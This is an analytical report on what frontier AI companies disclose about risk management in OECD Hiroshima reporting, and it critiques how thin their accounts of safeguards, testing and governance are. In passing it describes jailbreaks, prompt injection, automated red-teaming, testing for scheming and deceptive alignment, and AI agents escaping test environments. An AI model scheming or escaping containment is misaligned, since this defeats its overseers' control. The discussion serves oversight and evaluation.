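# What frontier AI companies disclose about risk management and governance in voluntary safety reports

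## What voluntary AI safety reports are and where they came from

A voluntary AI safety report describes how a company that builds or uses artificial intelligence looks for risks in its systems and what it does about them. The company has no legal duty to publish it, although the law in some places now requires part of this reporting. The most important reports come from developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The most detailed format they share is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a set of 39 questions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has run since February 2025. Organisations use it to report how they apply a code of conduct for advanced AI that the Group of Seven (G7) governments agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process, often shortened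 to HAIP in official papers. One organisation's published set of answers is called a submission.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists several groups with a use for these reports: researchers, policymakers, business customers choosing a supplier, and other AI companies comparing their own practice. Actual readership is probably small. The study's survey of the AI community drew 110 responses, and about half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

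For example, the OECD's first question asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company answered that it scores the capabilities of its models. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. Each score marks a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI also described its enterprise risk management, which is a company's general system for tracking all its risks, with risk owners, a register and reports to senior management. OpenAI uses this system to sort risks by type, weigh their likelihood and impact, and judge each one acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. It then lists eight areas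 of concern, from help with chemical and biological attacks to bias between groups of users.

OpenAI's answer is long, but it doesn't state how capable a model must be to score High, or how likely a harm must be before the company calls it unacceptable. Readers have to look up the scores in a separate OpenAI policy, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day, answers the same question with one sentence that refers readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website.

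### Three kinds of document

Such pointers are common because companies spread their account of risk over several documents. Some describe the company as a whole, some describe a policy for future models, and others describe a single model.

A Hiroshima submission describes the company as a whole, including how it tests, who oversees the work, how staff learn the rules and what happens after an incident. Corporate responsibility reports cover similar ground. Microsoft published its third annual Responsible AI Transparency Report in 2026. It covers revised internal standards, new tools for testing and monitoring, and work with outside groups, according to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026). Microsoft chooses the headings of its own report, while every organisation that makes a Hiroshima submission answers the OECD's questions.

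A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had compared the frameworks of twelve companies. In these policies, companies mostly promise to apply particular safeguards if a future model reaches a given threshold. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the second version of its questionnaire, cites the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from 2024, as a source of such thresholds.

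A system card is a document that a company publishes with a particular model, reporting its test results, limits and safeguards. In its submission, OpenAI refers to the cards for GPT-4o and o1. Before GPT-4o's release, more than 100 outside testers working in 45 languages red-teamed it, meaning they attacked it on purpose to find out how it fails. The o1 card contains findings by two independent laboratories. Apollo tested the model for scheming, and METR tested how well it could work autonomously and do AI research. Anthropic states that it publishes a card, or an addendum to an earlier one, with each model release.

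One risk is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The frontier safety framework sets the level of ability at which the company must act on that risk. The system card gives the test results for one model. The Hiroshima submission should explain who runs such tests and how the results reach the people who decide on a release. To know whether the company handled the risk well, a reader needs all three documents and needs them to agree.

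Voluntary reports don't always separate company-wide practice from documentation of specific models. Bogen and colleagues sorted the first 24 Hiroshima submissions and found that 13 described company-wide practice, 10 mixed the two, and one dealt mainly with models. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure which it wanted.

### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

The current round of voluntary reporting dates to 2023. In May, at a summit in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders started a process on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). In July, a group of leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Inflection, an American developer,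 praised the G7 in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for extending commitments like these beyond the United States.

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. Their digital and technology ministers endorsed the wider policy package on 1 December, a step that Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the first such package among the G7's democratic leaders. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and they are to follow it in line with a risk-based approach, with more care where the danger is greater. The code has 11 actions. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society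 group, gives them in short form:

1. risk identification
2. monitoring for vulnerabilities after deployment
3. public reporting
4. information sharing
5. AI governance and risk management
6. security controls
7. content provenance (ways of showing where a text or image came from)
8. safety research
9. AI for global challenges
10. technical standards
11. safeguards on the data that go into a model

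A voluntary code gives outsiders no way to see who follows it. The G7 ministers addressed this at Trento on 15 March 2024, when they called for "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring" how organisations that commit to the code apply it, and asked the OECD to develop them. The OECD produced a questionnaire that the organisations fill in about themselves. This is a weak form of monitoring, but few organisations might have volunteered for a stronger one.

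The OECD tested a draft reporting form between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations took part, from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They included technology companies, start-ups, universities, research institutes and firms that sell AI auditing. The form, OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the code's 11 actions and mixed yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions. Respondents had to complete it in a single session.

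Pilot participants liked the code's coverage but had complaints about the questionnaire. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records requests to merge repetitive questions, explain key terms and align the questionnaire with other voluntary reporting schemes. Some participants also worried about how the OECD would use and share their answers, especially those involving confidential information. The OECD revised the questionnaire and, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, launched it on 7 February 2025 to coincide with the AI Action Summit in Paris.

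### The seven sections

The final form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, regroups the 11 actions under seven headings.

| Section | What the organisation describes | Questions | Actions of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How it classifies AI risks and tests for them | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | What it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects data, privacy and its models | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
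| 3. Transparency reporting | What it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits and training data | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | Where AI risk sits in its governance, how it trains staff and how it deals with incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | How users can recognise an AI system or AI-made content | 2 | 7, 10 |
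| 6. Research and investment | What safety research it does and funds | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | What it does for education, social benefit and the UN's development goals | 4 | 9 |

Most of the questions are about risk and governance, with 24 of the 39 in sections 1, 2 and 4. Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, takes a yes or no answer. The other 38 have an open text box, where an organisation may write anything from one line to several pages. Some of the repetition that pilot participants disliked remains, as technical standards come up in sections 1, 4 and 5.

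Section 2 is the natural place for companies to describe layered controls, which are safeguards placed in sequence so that one may catch what an earlier one misses. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a summary of the first reports, found that all participants claimed to have them. Since every participant makes this claim, the useful information is which layers a company names and how it knows that they work.

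At the end of the form, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful "to the best of your knowledge". This is an attestation, a company's own signed statement that what it reports is true as far as it knows. The OECD does not provide assurance, which is a check of the company's statements by an independent party. It states on its website that it does not review or verify submissions before publishing them.

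### Who has reported

The first 19 submissions were published in April 2025. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the Japanese groups NTT, KDDI, SoftBank, NEC and Fujitsu, a few small consultancies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Amazon followed in October. By late November 2025, Bogen and colleagues counted 24 organisations. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, while South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania had one each. Eighteen of the 24 had 250 or more employees and three had fewer than ten. Larger organisations did not consistently submit longer reports. Bogen and colleagues give page counts of 60 for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 14 for the school and 10 for Anthropic.

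These organisations have very different roles in AI. Developers build models, deployers put models into use, often ones built by others, and a large company may do both. Eight of the 24 organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. An average over all submissions is therefore a poor guide to frontier AI. The relevant submissions in the first round are those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

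The number also depends on the date of the count, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's 2025 analysis, is based on 20 submissions, and the Brookings study is based on 24. The Indian company Infosys brought the total to 25 at the end of December 2025, and it had not changed by early May 2026. Governments signed up faster than companies. By March 2026, CAIDP counted 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group, whose member governments support the Hiroshima process.

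Meta and xAI, both American developers of large models, are not among the first 25. No Chinese company is either; only organisations in OECD countries, in member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, and in places that adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence are eligible. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire had submitted their own answers by the time Bogen and colleagues wrote.

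Participation then grew quickly. When the OECD launched a simpler version 2.0 in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD published 31 new submissions on 2 October and four more in November, which brought the total to 60. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School have now reported twice. Ten of the 35 new submissions came from France, including one from RATP, the Paris transport operator. France held the G7 presidency that year and had been absent from the first round. Mistral AI, the best-known French model developer, had pledged a report, but it was not on the list at the end of November.

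## How a Hiroshima report is written, submitted and published

An organisation writes a Hiroshima report by answering a questionnaire on the OECD's website. It decides what the report will cover, collects answers from its departments, gets management to approve the text and submits it online. The OECD then makes a few formal checks and publishes the answers in full.

### The questions

Of the 39 questions in the OECD's first questionnaire, 15 ask how an organisation does something, 18 begin with "does", "is" or "are", and six begin with "what" or "when".

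The wording of a question affects what a reader can learn from the answer. "How does your organization protect intellectual property?" is worded as if the organisation does protect it, so one with no such practice has to volunteer that fact. A question that begins with "does" should get a yes or no, but an organisation can fill the open text box with related work without answering directly.

Many questions also ask several things at once. Question 1e asks whether the organisation uses risk metrics and with what caveats, whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it offers incentives for doing so. Question 2g, on security, has five numbered parts, from how the organisation assesses cybersecurity risks to whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, but only one answer box. A company can write a page about access controls, leave out insider threats,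 and still have answered 2g. Anyone counting the companies that run an insider-threat programme must read every answer and decide how to count companies that don't mention one.

### Choosing the scope

The first questionnaire has no question about what the report covers, so each organisation decides for itself. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) advises organisations to settle three points before they write: whether they are reporting as a developer or a service provider, who their readers are, and which unit they are describing. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi work at three Japanese universities and had help from the OECD, Japanese ministries and companies that had already reported.

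A report can cover a single model (such as a language model), a service or the whole organisation. A report on a service explains how the organisation runs a product and deals with its users, and a report on the organisation covers company-wide policies and oversight. Organisations may combine these levels, but Ema and colleagues recommend stating at the start which ones the report covers.

Without that label, it can be hard to tell which models an answer covers. OpenAI describes its red-teaming in general terms, then gives the example of GPT-4o, which outside testers had access to for several months before release. The answer doesn't show whether OpenAI tests every model this way.

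### Drafting and approval

Ema and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a coordinator or a small team.
2. Collect existing documents and define the scope.
3. Work out what is missing, which departments can supply it and who has to approve it.
4. Hold meetings to agree on the text, and obtain approval.
5. Submit the report on the OECD's platform.
6. Update it every year.

The coordinator needs to understand ethical, legal and technical material and to get departments to agree on a text. Each department may draft and approve its own part before a joint review. Much of the content already exists in risk policies, earlier transparency reports, press releases and technical blogs, and according to the paper, organisations can attach public documents instead of writing new text.

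Companies describe a similar process in the handbook. Microsoft started from its Frontier Governance Framework, Responsible AI Transparency Report and internal Responsible AI Standard, and its legal, technical and policy teams went through several drafts. At SoftBank, the AI Governance Promotion Office led the work.

Staff at KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources in seconds. They then checked the drafts, consulted colleagues and obtained executive approval. KDDI found the method highly effective, partly because a draft made from public sources raises no confidentiality problem. But such a draft can only rearrange what the company has already published, so anything new has to come from the people who review it. KDDI's account is unusually frank, and it's unclear how many other companies work this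 way.

New reporters can also borrow from earlier reports. The handbook comes with a worksheet of sample answers generalised from the April 2025 submissions. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also draws common elements and best practices from first-round answers. These materials help small firms that have no governance team. However, two companies may use similar wording because they worked from the same template, so similar wording is weak evidence of similar practice.

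Companies can also take text from their legal compliance work. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the newer version of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA staff report that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it, but it must still decide how much to make public.

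Companies seem to find it hardest to decide how much to disclose. Uncertainty about this comes up repeatedly in *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's website about interviews with reporting companies. Ema and colleagues advise organisations not to leave a box empty. If a measure doesn't exist yet, they recommend writing "not yet implemented" or "under consideration" and adding the reason or a timeline.

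Finally, the organisation ticks the attestation box. According to the OECD, by submitting the report it also confirms that it has all the necessary internal authorisations and accepts responsibility for anything it discloses by accident. The questionnaire has no line for the name or position of the person who approved the report, so the attestation comes from the organisation as a whole, and a reader can't tell whether a board member or a policy manager approved it.

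### What the OECD checks

The rules are in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD's staff verify that

- the organisation is based in an eligible country or territory,
- it has answered every question, and
- its links and other supporting materials are accessible.

The OECD does not assess the substance of the answers. It may ask for supporting information that it won't publish, or for extra submissions between annual reports.

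These checks are easy to pass. The OECD published Anthropic's first submission, in which most answers only direct the reader to another page, so a link evidently counts as an answer. A working link shows only that the page existed on the day of the check, not that it answers the question or will have the same text a year later.

The website shows the name and logo of each organisation that commits to the code of conduct and completes the questionnaire, under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that this neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code, although a customer who sees the logo could easily assume otherwise.

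The OECD can remove an organisation if it turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without completing a report, fails to answer a request for a further submission in time, or has either acted out of line with its report or knowingly given inaccurate information. Only the last rule connects the report with the company's conduct. Since OECD staff don't verify the substance of reports, a journalist, regulator or employee would probably have to discover the violation. The published rules don't include a complaints procedure.

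### Annual updates

Organisations must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. According to Ema and colleagues, the OECD notifies the contact person when a report has gone unchanged for more than a year, and may remove the report if the organisation still doesn't update it.

Most of the first reporters missed the 12-month deadline for renewing their reports. The OECD lists 20 reports dated February to May 2025. Fourteen of the 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had a second report on the list by the end of November 2026, but the OECD had received these between June and September 2026, after the 12 months had passed. NTT is an exception because it had also updated its first report in September 2025. The other six organisations, among them SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not renewed, and their reports were at least 18 months old.

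The later reporters were slightly better at renewing on time. Hitachi and Infosys, which first reported in November and December 2025, renewed within a year. Amazon, the Danish company Milestone and the Japanese company ABEJA did not renew by their anniversaries in October and November 2026. In all, nine of the first 25 organisations were overdue at the end of November, and the OECD still listed all of them.

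The OECD caused some of the delay. In March 2026 it announced that a new version of the questionnaire would be available shortly, and it launched that version on 28 May. An organisation whose report was due in April had good reason to wait rather than fill in the old form. But the wait for the new version doesn't explain why six organisations had still not renewed half a year after the launch.

When Ema and colleagues wrote in November 2025, the OECD published reports as PDF files, and each update replaced the earlier version. The OECD's list has one NTT report for 2025, dated 11 April, and no separate entry for the September update. Ema and colleagues proposed a version history, a search function for individual questions, and a field where organisations would state what had changed. By November 2026 the OECD listed the 2025 and 2026 reports side by side, so readers can now compare two years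 of reports from 16 organisations, though the questions changed in between.

### Two ways to answer

The first submissions of OpenAI and Anthropic, both from 15 April 2025, show how much freedom companies have in answering the form. In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic only referred the reader elsewhere, nearly always to a named section of its Transparency Hub. OpenAI wrote out most of its answers and added links for detail.

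For example, the OECD asks when and how testing takes place in secure environments. OpenAI names three situations: tests of models that few people have seen yet, tests with sensitive data, and red-team exercises that could leak. It says it restricts access to these environments, logs activity in them and monitors them. Anthropic answers in one sentence, which refers to a hub section called "Security During External Testing". Anthropic also answers the five-part security question in one sentence, with two pointers, so the reader has to search the hub to find out which of the five parts Anthropic covers.

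OpenAI's approach makes it easier to compare companies, because its answers appear under the same questions as everyone else's. With Anthropic, the reader must find the right passage on the hub, under headings the company chose, and match it to the question. However, OpenAI's full-sentence answers are not always precise. OpenAI refers to "high security standards" without naming one. Its answer on harmful bias repeats several sentences from its answer on identifying risks, and one answer in section 2 begins by referring the reader to sections 1 and 2.

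The difference matters more for comparisons over time. OpenAI's answers from April 2025 still show what the company stated that month, while Anthropic's pointers lead to pages that it keeps revising. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the hub page for most of them, now explains which of the company's policies serves to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI signed in September 2025. A reader who follows the April 2025 pointers therefore finds text that Anthropic wrote later. The attestation covers accuracy at the time of submission, so it may not apply to the text the reader finds.

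Anthropic's approach lets the company maintain one account of its practices instead of several that might contradict each other, and it gives customers more current information. Attaching an archived copy of the hub to the submission would have kept these advantages while preserving a record of what the hub contained at the time.

Anthropic did write out a few answers. All its staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterward, and they learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy during onboarding. These are among the few statements in the submission that readers can compare directly with other companies' statements.

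### Version 2.0

Before the launch, the OECD tested the new form with organisations from seven countries. Companies that report also helped write the questions. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft worked in the informal task force that developed the new version, and Salesforce says in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that it contributed too. Developers also had input into the first version. According to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the organisation was "informed by leading AI developers" when it designed the form.

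In the handbook, Microsoft had asked for separate modules for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD adopted the distinction more loosely. An organisation first ticks its role or roles, and the OECD marks each question with the roles it recommends should answer it. For example, it recommends the question about sources of training data for model developers and the one about governance for all organisations.

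The seven sections remain, but most questions now combine a list of boxes to tick with space for an explanation.

| Topic | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying risk | One open question | Five options to tick, then an open question on how the organisation decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable" |
| Release decisions | An open question on testing before a model leaves development | An open question on who decides, on what evidence, and with whose approval |
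| Security | One open question in five parts | Separate lists for policies, technical controls, valuable assets and insider risk, then a description |
| Governance | An open question on how AI risk management fits in | A list of bodies involved, then an open question on who has final accountability |
| AI agents | No question | A question on whether the organisation builds or uses agents, then a list of controls |

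The new questions on thresholds and release decisions are better than the old ones because a company can't answer them fully without naming a criterion or a decision-maker. The security lists deal with the problem of the shared text box, since an empty box next to insider risk is easy to see. The form is not much shorter, with 31 numbered questions and more than 40 lettered follow-ups. It is easier for small organisations mainly because ticking a box takes less time than writing a paragraph, and because they can now save a draft and return to it.

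A ticked box does not show how much a company does. A company can tick "Conduct post-deployment monitoring" whether it has two people reading user complaints or a large team with automated detection. Some options are also closer to legal arguments than to safeguards. Under copyright, an organisation can tick that its AI training is a "non-consumptive use" of data, or that it prepares data in a "transformative" process. Both terms are familiar from US disputes over fair use, in which AI companies defend their use of copyrighted works.

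The first results come from the questions on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with tools under limited human supervision. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations that had reported by September build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and six reported none. Eight assess the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can reach, not just the model. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees. The OECD could count these practices quickly because it had asked everyone the same question. But the count gives a frontier developer and a tiny consultancy equal weight, and it rests on the organisations' own descriptions.

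The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September 2026. Its list gives publication dates rather than submission dates, so outsiders can't see who met that deadline. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a first overview from 23 November, the full analytical report will come later and will now cover all reports received by 15 January 2027.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 pledges to report at the launch in May, but only about 20 of those organisations had a new report on the list by the end of November. OpenAI and Microsoft kept their pledges. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi reported without being on the OECD's list of pledges. Amazon and SoftBank had pledged but had no new report listed by then, and Mistral AI had none either. All three must report by mid-January to be included in the OECD's analysis.

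## What companies say about layered risk controls

No single safeguard stops every harmful use of an AI model. A model that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions may answer the same request when it is disguised, and a filter will miss wording that its designers did not foresee. Companies therefore place several safeguards in sequence. OpenAI, for example, says that filtering training data can't deal with harms that depend on context, so it does most of its effective testing and mitigation later and treats the filters as "an additional layer of defense".

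The OECD found that every participant in the first round of Hiroshima reporting described a multi-layered strategy. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a list of ten findings from that round, groups the layers into procedural measures (secure testing environments and gradual release) and technical ones (data filtering, fine-tuning and output moderation). Even a consultancy that uses someone else's model can truthfully report several of these.

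OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe their layers of risk controls mainly in section 2 of the questionnaire. Anthropic only refers to its website in that section, so its submission alone doesn't show which layers it has.

### Before release: data, training and tests

Developers can remove harmful material before a model learns from it. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are smaller models that sort content into categories, and its Moderation API, which flags harmful content. It removes child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence, filters explicit images from the data for image generators, and reduces personal information. Google filters out data that violates its strictest policies. It also labels some of the data, for example by toxicity, which makes later safety training easier. Amazon says only that it curates data from licensed, proprietary, open-source and public sources.

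None of the three companies says what share of its data it removed or how the removal affected the model. A company could measure that effect by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing what they can do. OpenAI's examples concern offensive or illegal content. They don't include technical knowledge about biological or chemical weapons, although OpenAI's capability thresholds cover those risks.

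The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. Amazon names the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments of its answers guide further training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information, targeted political persuasion and the recitation of copyrighted works. Google adds system instructions, standing directions given to the model along with the user's request. Microsoft calls similar text "meta-prompts" and says its Copilot assistant declines to provide song lyrics.

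To judge refusal training, a reader needs to know what share of harmful requests the model refuses, with separate figures for plain and disguised requests. The reader also needs to know what share of harmless requests it refuses, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

Testing before release blocks nothing by itself, but it shows where the other layers fail. Google distinguishes evaluations, which mostly cover known risks, from red-teaming, which also looks for unknown ones. Microsoft describes an automated method with three parts:

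1. the AI system under test,
2. an AI model that plays a hostile user and talks to the system,
3. another AI model that judges each exchange, following instructions from human experts.

Microsoft's staff compare the AI judge's labels with human labels and adjust the instructions. They then calculate risk metrics and use them to decide which safeguards need work. An AI Red Team independent of the product teams tests the highest-risk systems by hand, while product teams usually test the rest themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that many common benchmarks translate poorly to real use and cover fewer languages than the models do. Its account of the method omits the resulting metrics and how often the AI judge's labels match human ones.

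When companies give numbers about testing, they mostly report how much testing they did. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. That total could reflect thorough testing or a large number of products. Readers would learn more from how many serious problems the team found and how many remained at launch.

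The depth of outside testing also varies. Google says some external groups tested Gemini 1.5 full time, while others tested it one or two days a week. Results also depend on which version was tested. OpenAI's outside testers had access to GPT-4o at several stages of its training and safeguards, so a problem in an early version may have disappeared by release, and a later change may have introduced a new one.

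Companies run some of these tests in secure environments. Microsoft's red team uses a secure virtual machine "whenever possible", and Google gives outside testers secure access to its test models. The 2025 answers deal mainly with access and data leaks. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that autonomous AI agents have since escaped their testing environments, so a current answer should also explain how the company contains the model being tested.

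Google also describes releasing products in stages, starting with internal testing, then trusted testers outside the company, and then a small portion of users. It adds countries and languages in phases and requires more tests and safeguards before allowing users under 18. If a safeguard fails early, fewer people are affected. However, Google doesn't say how long each stage lasts or what result would stop the next one, so a release may proceed on schedule regardless of test results.

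### After release: filters, monitoring and security

Amazon gives the clearest account of how filters work on a live system. For four of its Nova language models, each request goes through six steps:

1. The service receives the user's prompt.
2. A filter checks it against safety, fairness and other design goals.
3. The system may add material, for example from a customer's knowledge base.
4. The model writes an answer.
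5. A filter checks the answer.
6. The service returns the result.

Google filters inputs and outputs. It specifically mentions the threats of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. OpenAI uses output filters to block copyrighted text, and Microsoft combines classifiers with its meta-prompts.

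Customers may not use all of these filters. Microsoft promises to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of certain products if they have used the built-in guardrails. This condition suggests that some customers can run the products without the guardrails. If so, a test of the full set of filters would describe only some of the products built on the model.

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the filters let through. OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers and expert investigators, and reports that it has disrupted covert influence operations that used its models. These cases show that a later layer can catch what earlier ones missed, but they include only the operations that OpenAI found.

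OpenAI is more specific about how much traffic its safeguards against child sexual abuse material cover. It runs a classifier on all uploaded and generated images, and checks every upload against known abuse images. OpenAI does not say how much traffic its other monitoring covers.

Amazon's answers on monitoring are harder to reconcile. It says under privacy that Bedrock, the service through which customers use Nova, does not store or review their prompts or the model's responses. It reports under incidents that it monitors continuously through automated detection and content filters. These statements can both be true if software checks each exchange as it happens and keeps no copy. But without copies, an investigator would struggle to connect several harmless-looking requests that together amount to an attack. Amazon does not explain how it handles that case.

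Monitoring also produces false alarms, which can far outnumber real cases because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers receive about 10,000 false alarms and 90 real cases, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A reader therefore needs to know how many flags people review, how quickly they act, and whether a banned user can open a new account.

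AI agents make filtering and monitoring harder, because an agent can do damage by using a tool as well as by writing text. The OECD found that in the second round of Hiroshima reports, 16 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents described how they include agents in risk management throughout the system's life. One very small firm checks which tools each agent can reach and "what it could do without human action". OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that it monitors advanced agents in real time.

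The last layer protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or account bans, and can retrain it to weaken its refusals. The other layers therefore depend on weight security, except for data filtering, whose effects on the model would be hard to undo.

OpenAI grants access to unreleased weights only to people whose roles require it. It has an insider-threat team, and outside auditors review its security at least once a year. Microsoft encrypts weights in storage and in transit, applies stricter controls to highly capable models, and assumes in its red-team exercises that the attacker already has inside access. Google relies on a "zero-trust" design, in which being on the company network isn't enough to get access. Amazon refers the reader to an appendix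 of its safety framework.

These measures are plausible, but a reader can't tell which attackers they would stop. Keeping out a criminal group is easier than keeping out a state intelligence service. OpenAI and Microsoft cite ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security schemes that mainly cover general information security management. Readers would learn more from knowing how many people can copy a full set of weights and whether a simulated attack has managed to copy one.

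### Miss rates and overlap

Suppose that a company has three layers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer does not make a miss by another more likely, the share that gets through all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Of 100,000 harmful requests, 100 succeed.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests defeat all three layers, perhaps because they use a disguise that none of the layers recognises. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses 5 percentage points' worth of the other 95%, or about 5.3% of them. If these remaining misses are independent, the total is

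0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

About 5,000 of the 100,000 requests now succeed, fifty times as many as in the first case, although each layer performs just as well. If each of three layers misses 10% of requests, the share that gets past all three can be anywhere from zero, if no request defeats every layer, to 10%, if all three miss the same requests. A reader can therefore tell little about the combined protection from a list of layers, or even from their miss rates, without knowing how much the misses overlap.

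Adding a different kind of safeguard reduces risk more than adding another version of an existing one. In the second example, suppose a fourth layer also misses 10%. If it catches nine-tenths of the requests that got past the other three, the total falls from about 5% to about 0.5%. If those requests get past it too, the total stays at about 5%.

Different layers may miss the same harms. OpenAI lists its Moderation API both as a filter for training data and as a tool for detecting harmful content in use. If the two uses rely on similar models, harmful content that the API doesn't recognise could enter the training data and also go undetected in live use. Amazon tunes its models and its filters towards the same design goals, so both may fail to prevent a harm that those goals leave out. The two companies may have corrected for this, but they don't address it in their answers.

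Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%, unless the attacker opens another account. Account enforcement can therefore matter as much as a better filter, and a filter's miss rate per request doesn't measure how well a company stops a persistent attacker.

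A company can account for overlap in what its layers miss without publishing a miss rate for each one. Testers can send harmful requests to the complete system, as a customer would use it, and count how many succeed. That count includes the effect of any overlap for the requests tested. Separate miss rates still help the people who have to find the weak layer.

### How capability thresholds select the safeguards

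Companies vary the strength of their layered controls from model to model. They test what each model can do, then use the capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks to decide which models need stronger controls.

| Company | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability, with "High" and "Critical" scores | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: sufficient safeguards before further development |
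| Google | Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for deceptive alignment | Misuse: security for the weights, plus safety training, filtering and detection. Deceptive alignment: possibly automated monitoring |
| Microsoft | Risk from three tracked capabilities, rated from low to critical | Low or medium: deployment with appropriate safeguards. High or critical: further review and safeguards first |
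| Amazon | Critical Capability Thresholds in three areas | Appropriate safeguards before deployment |

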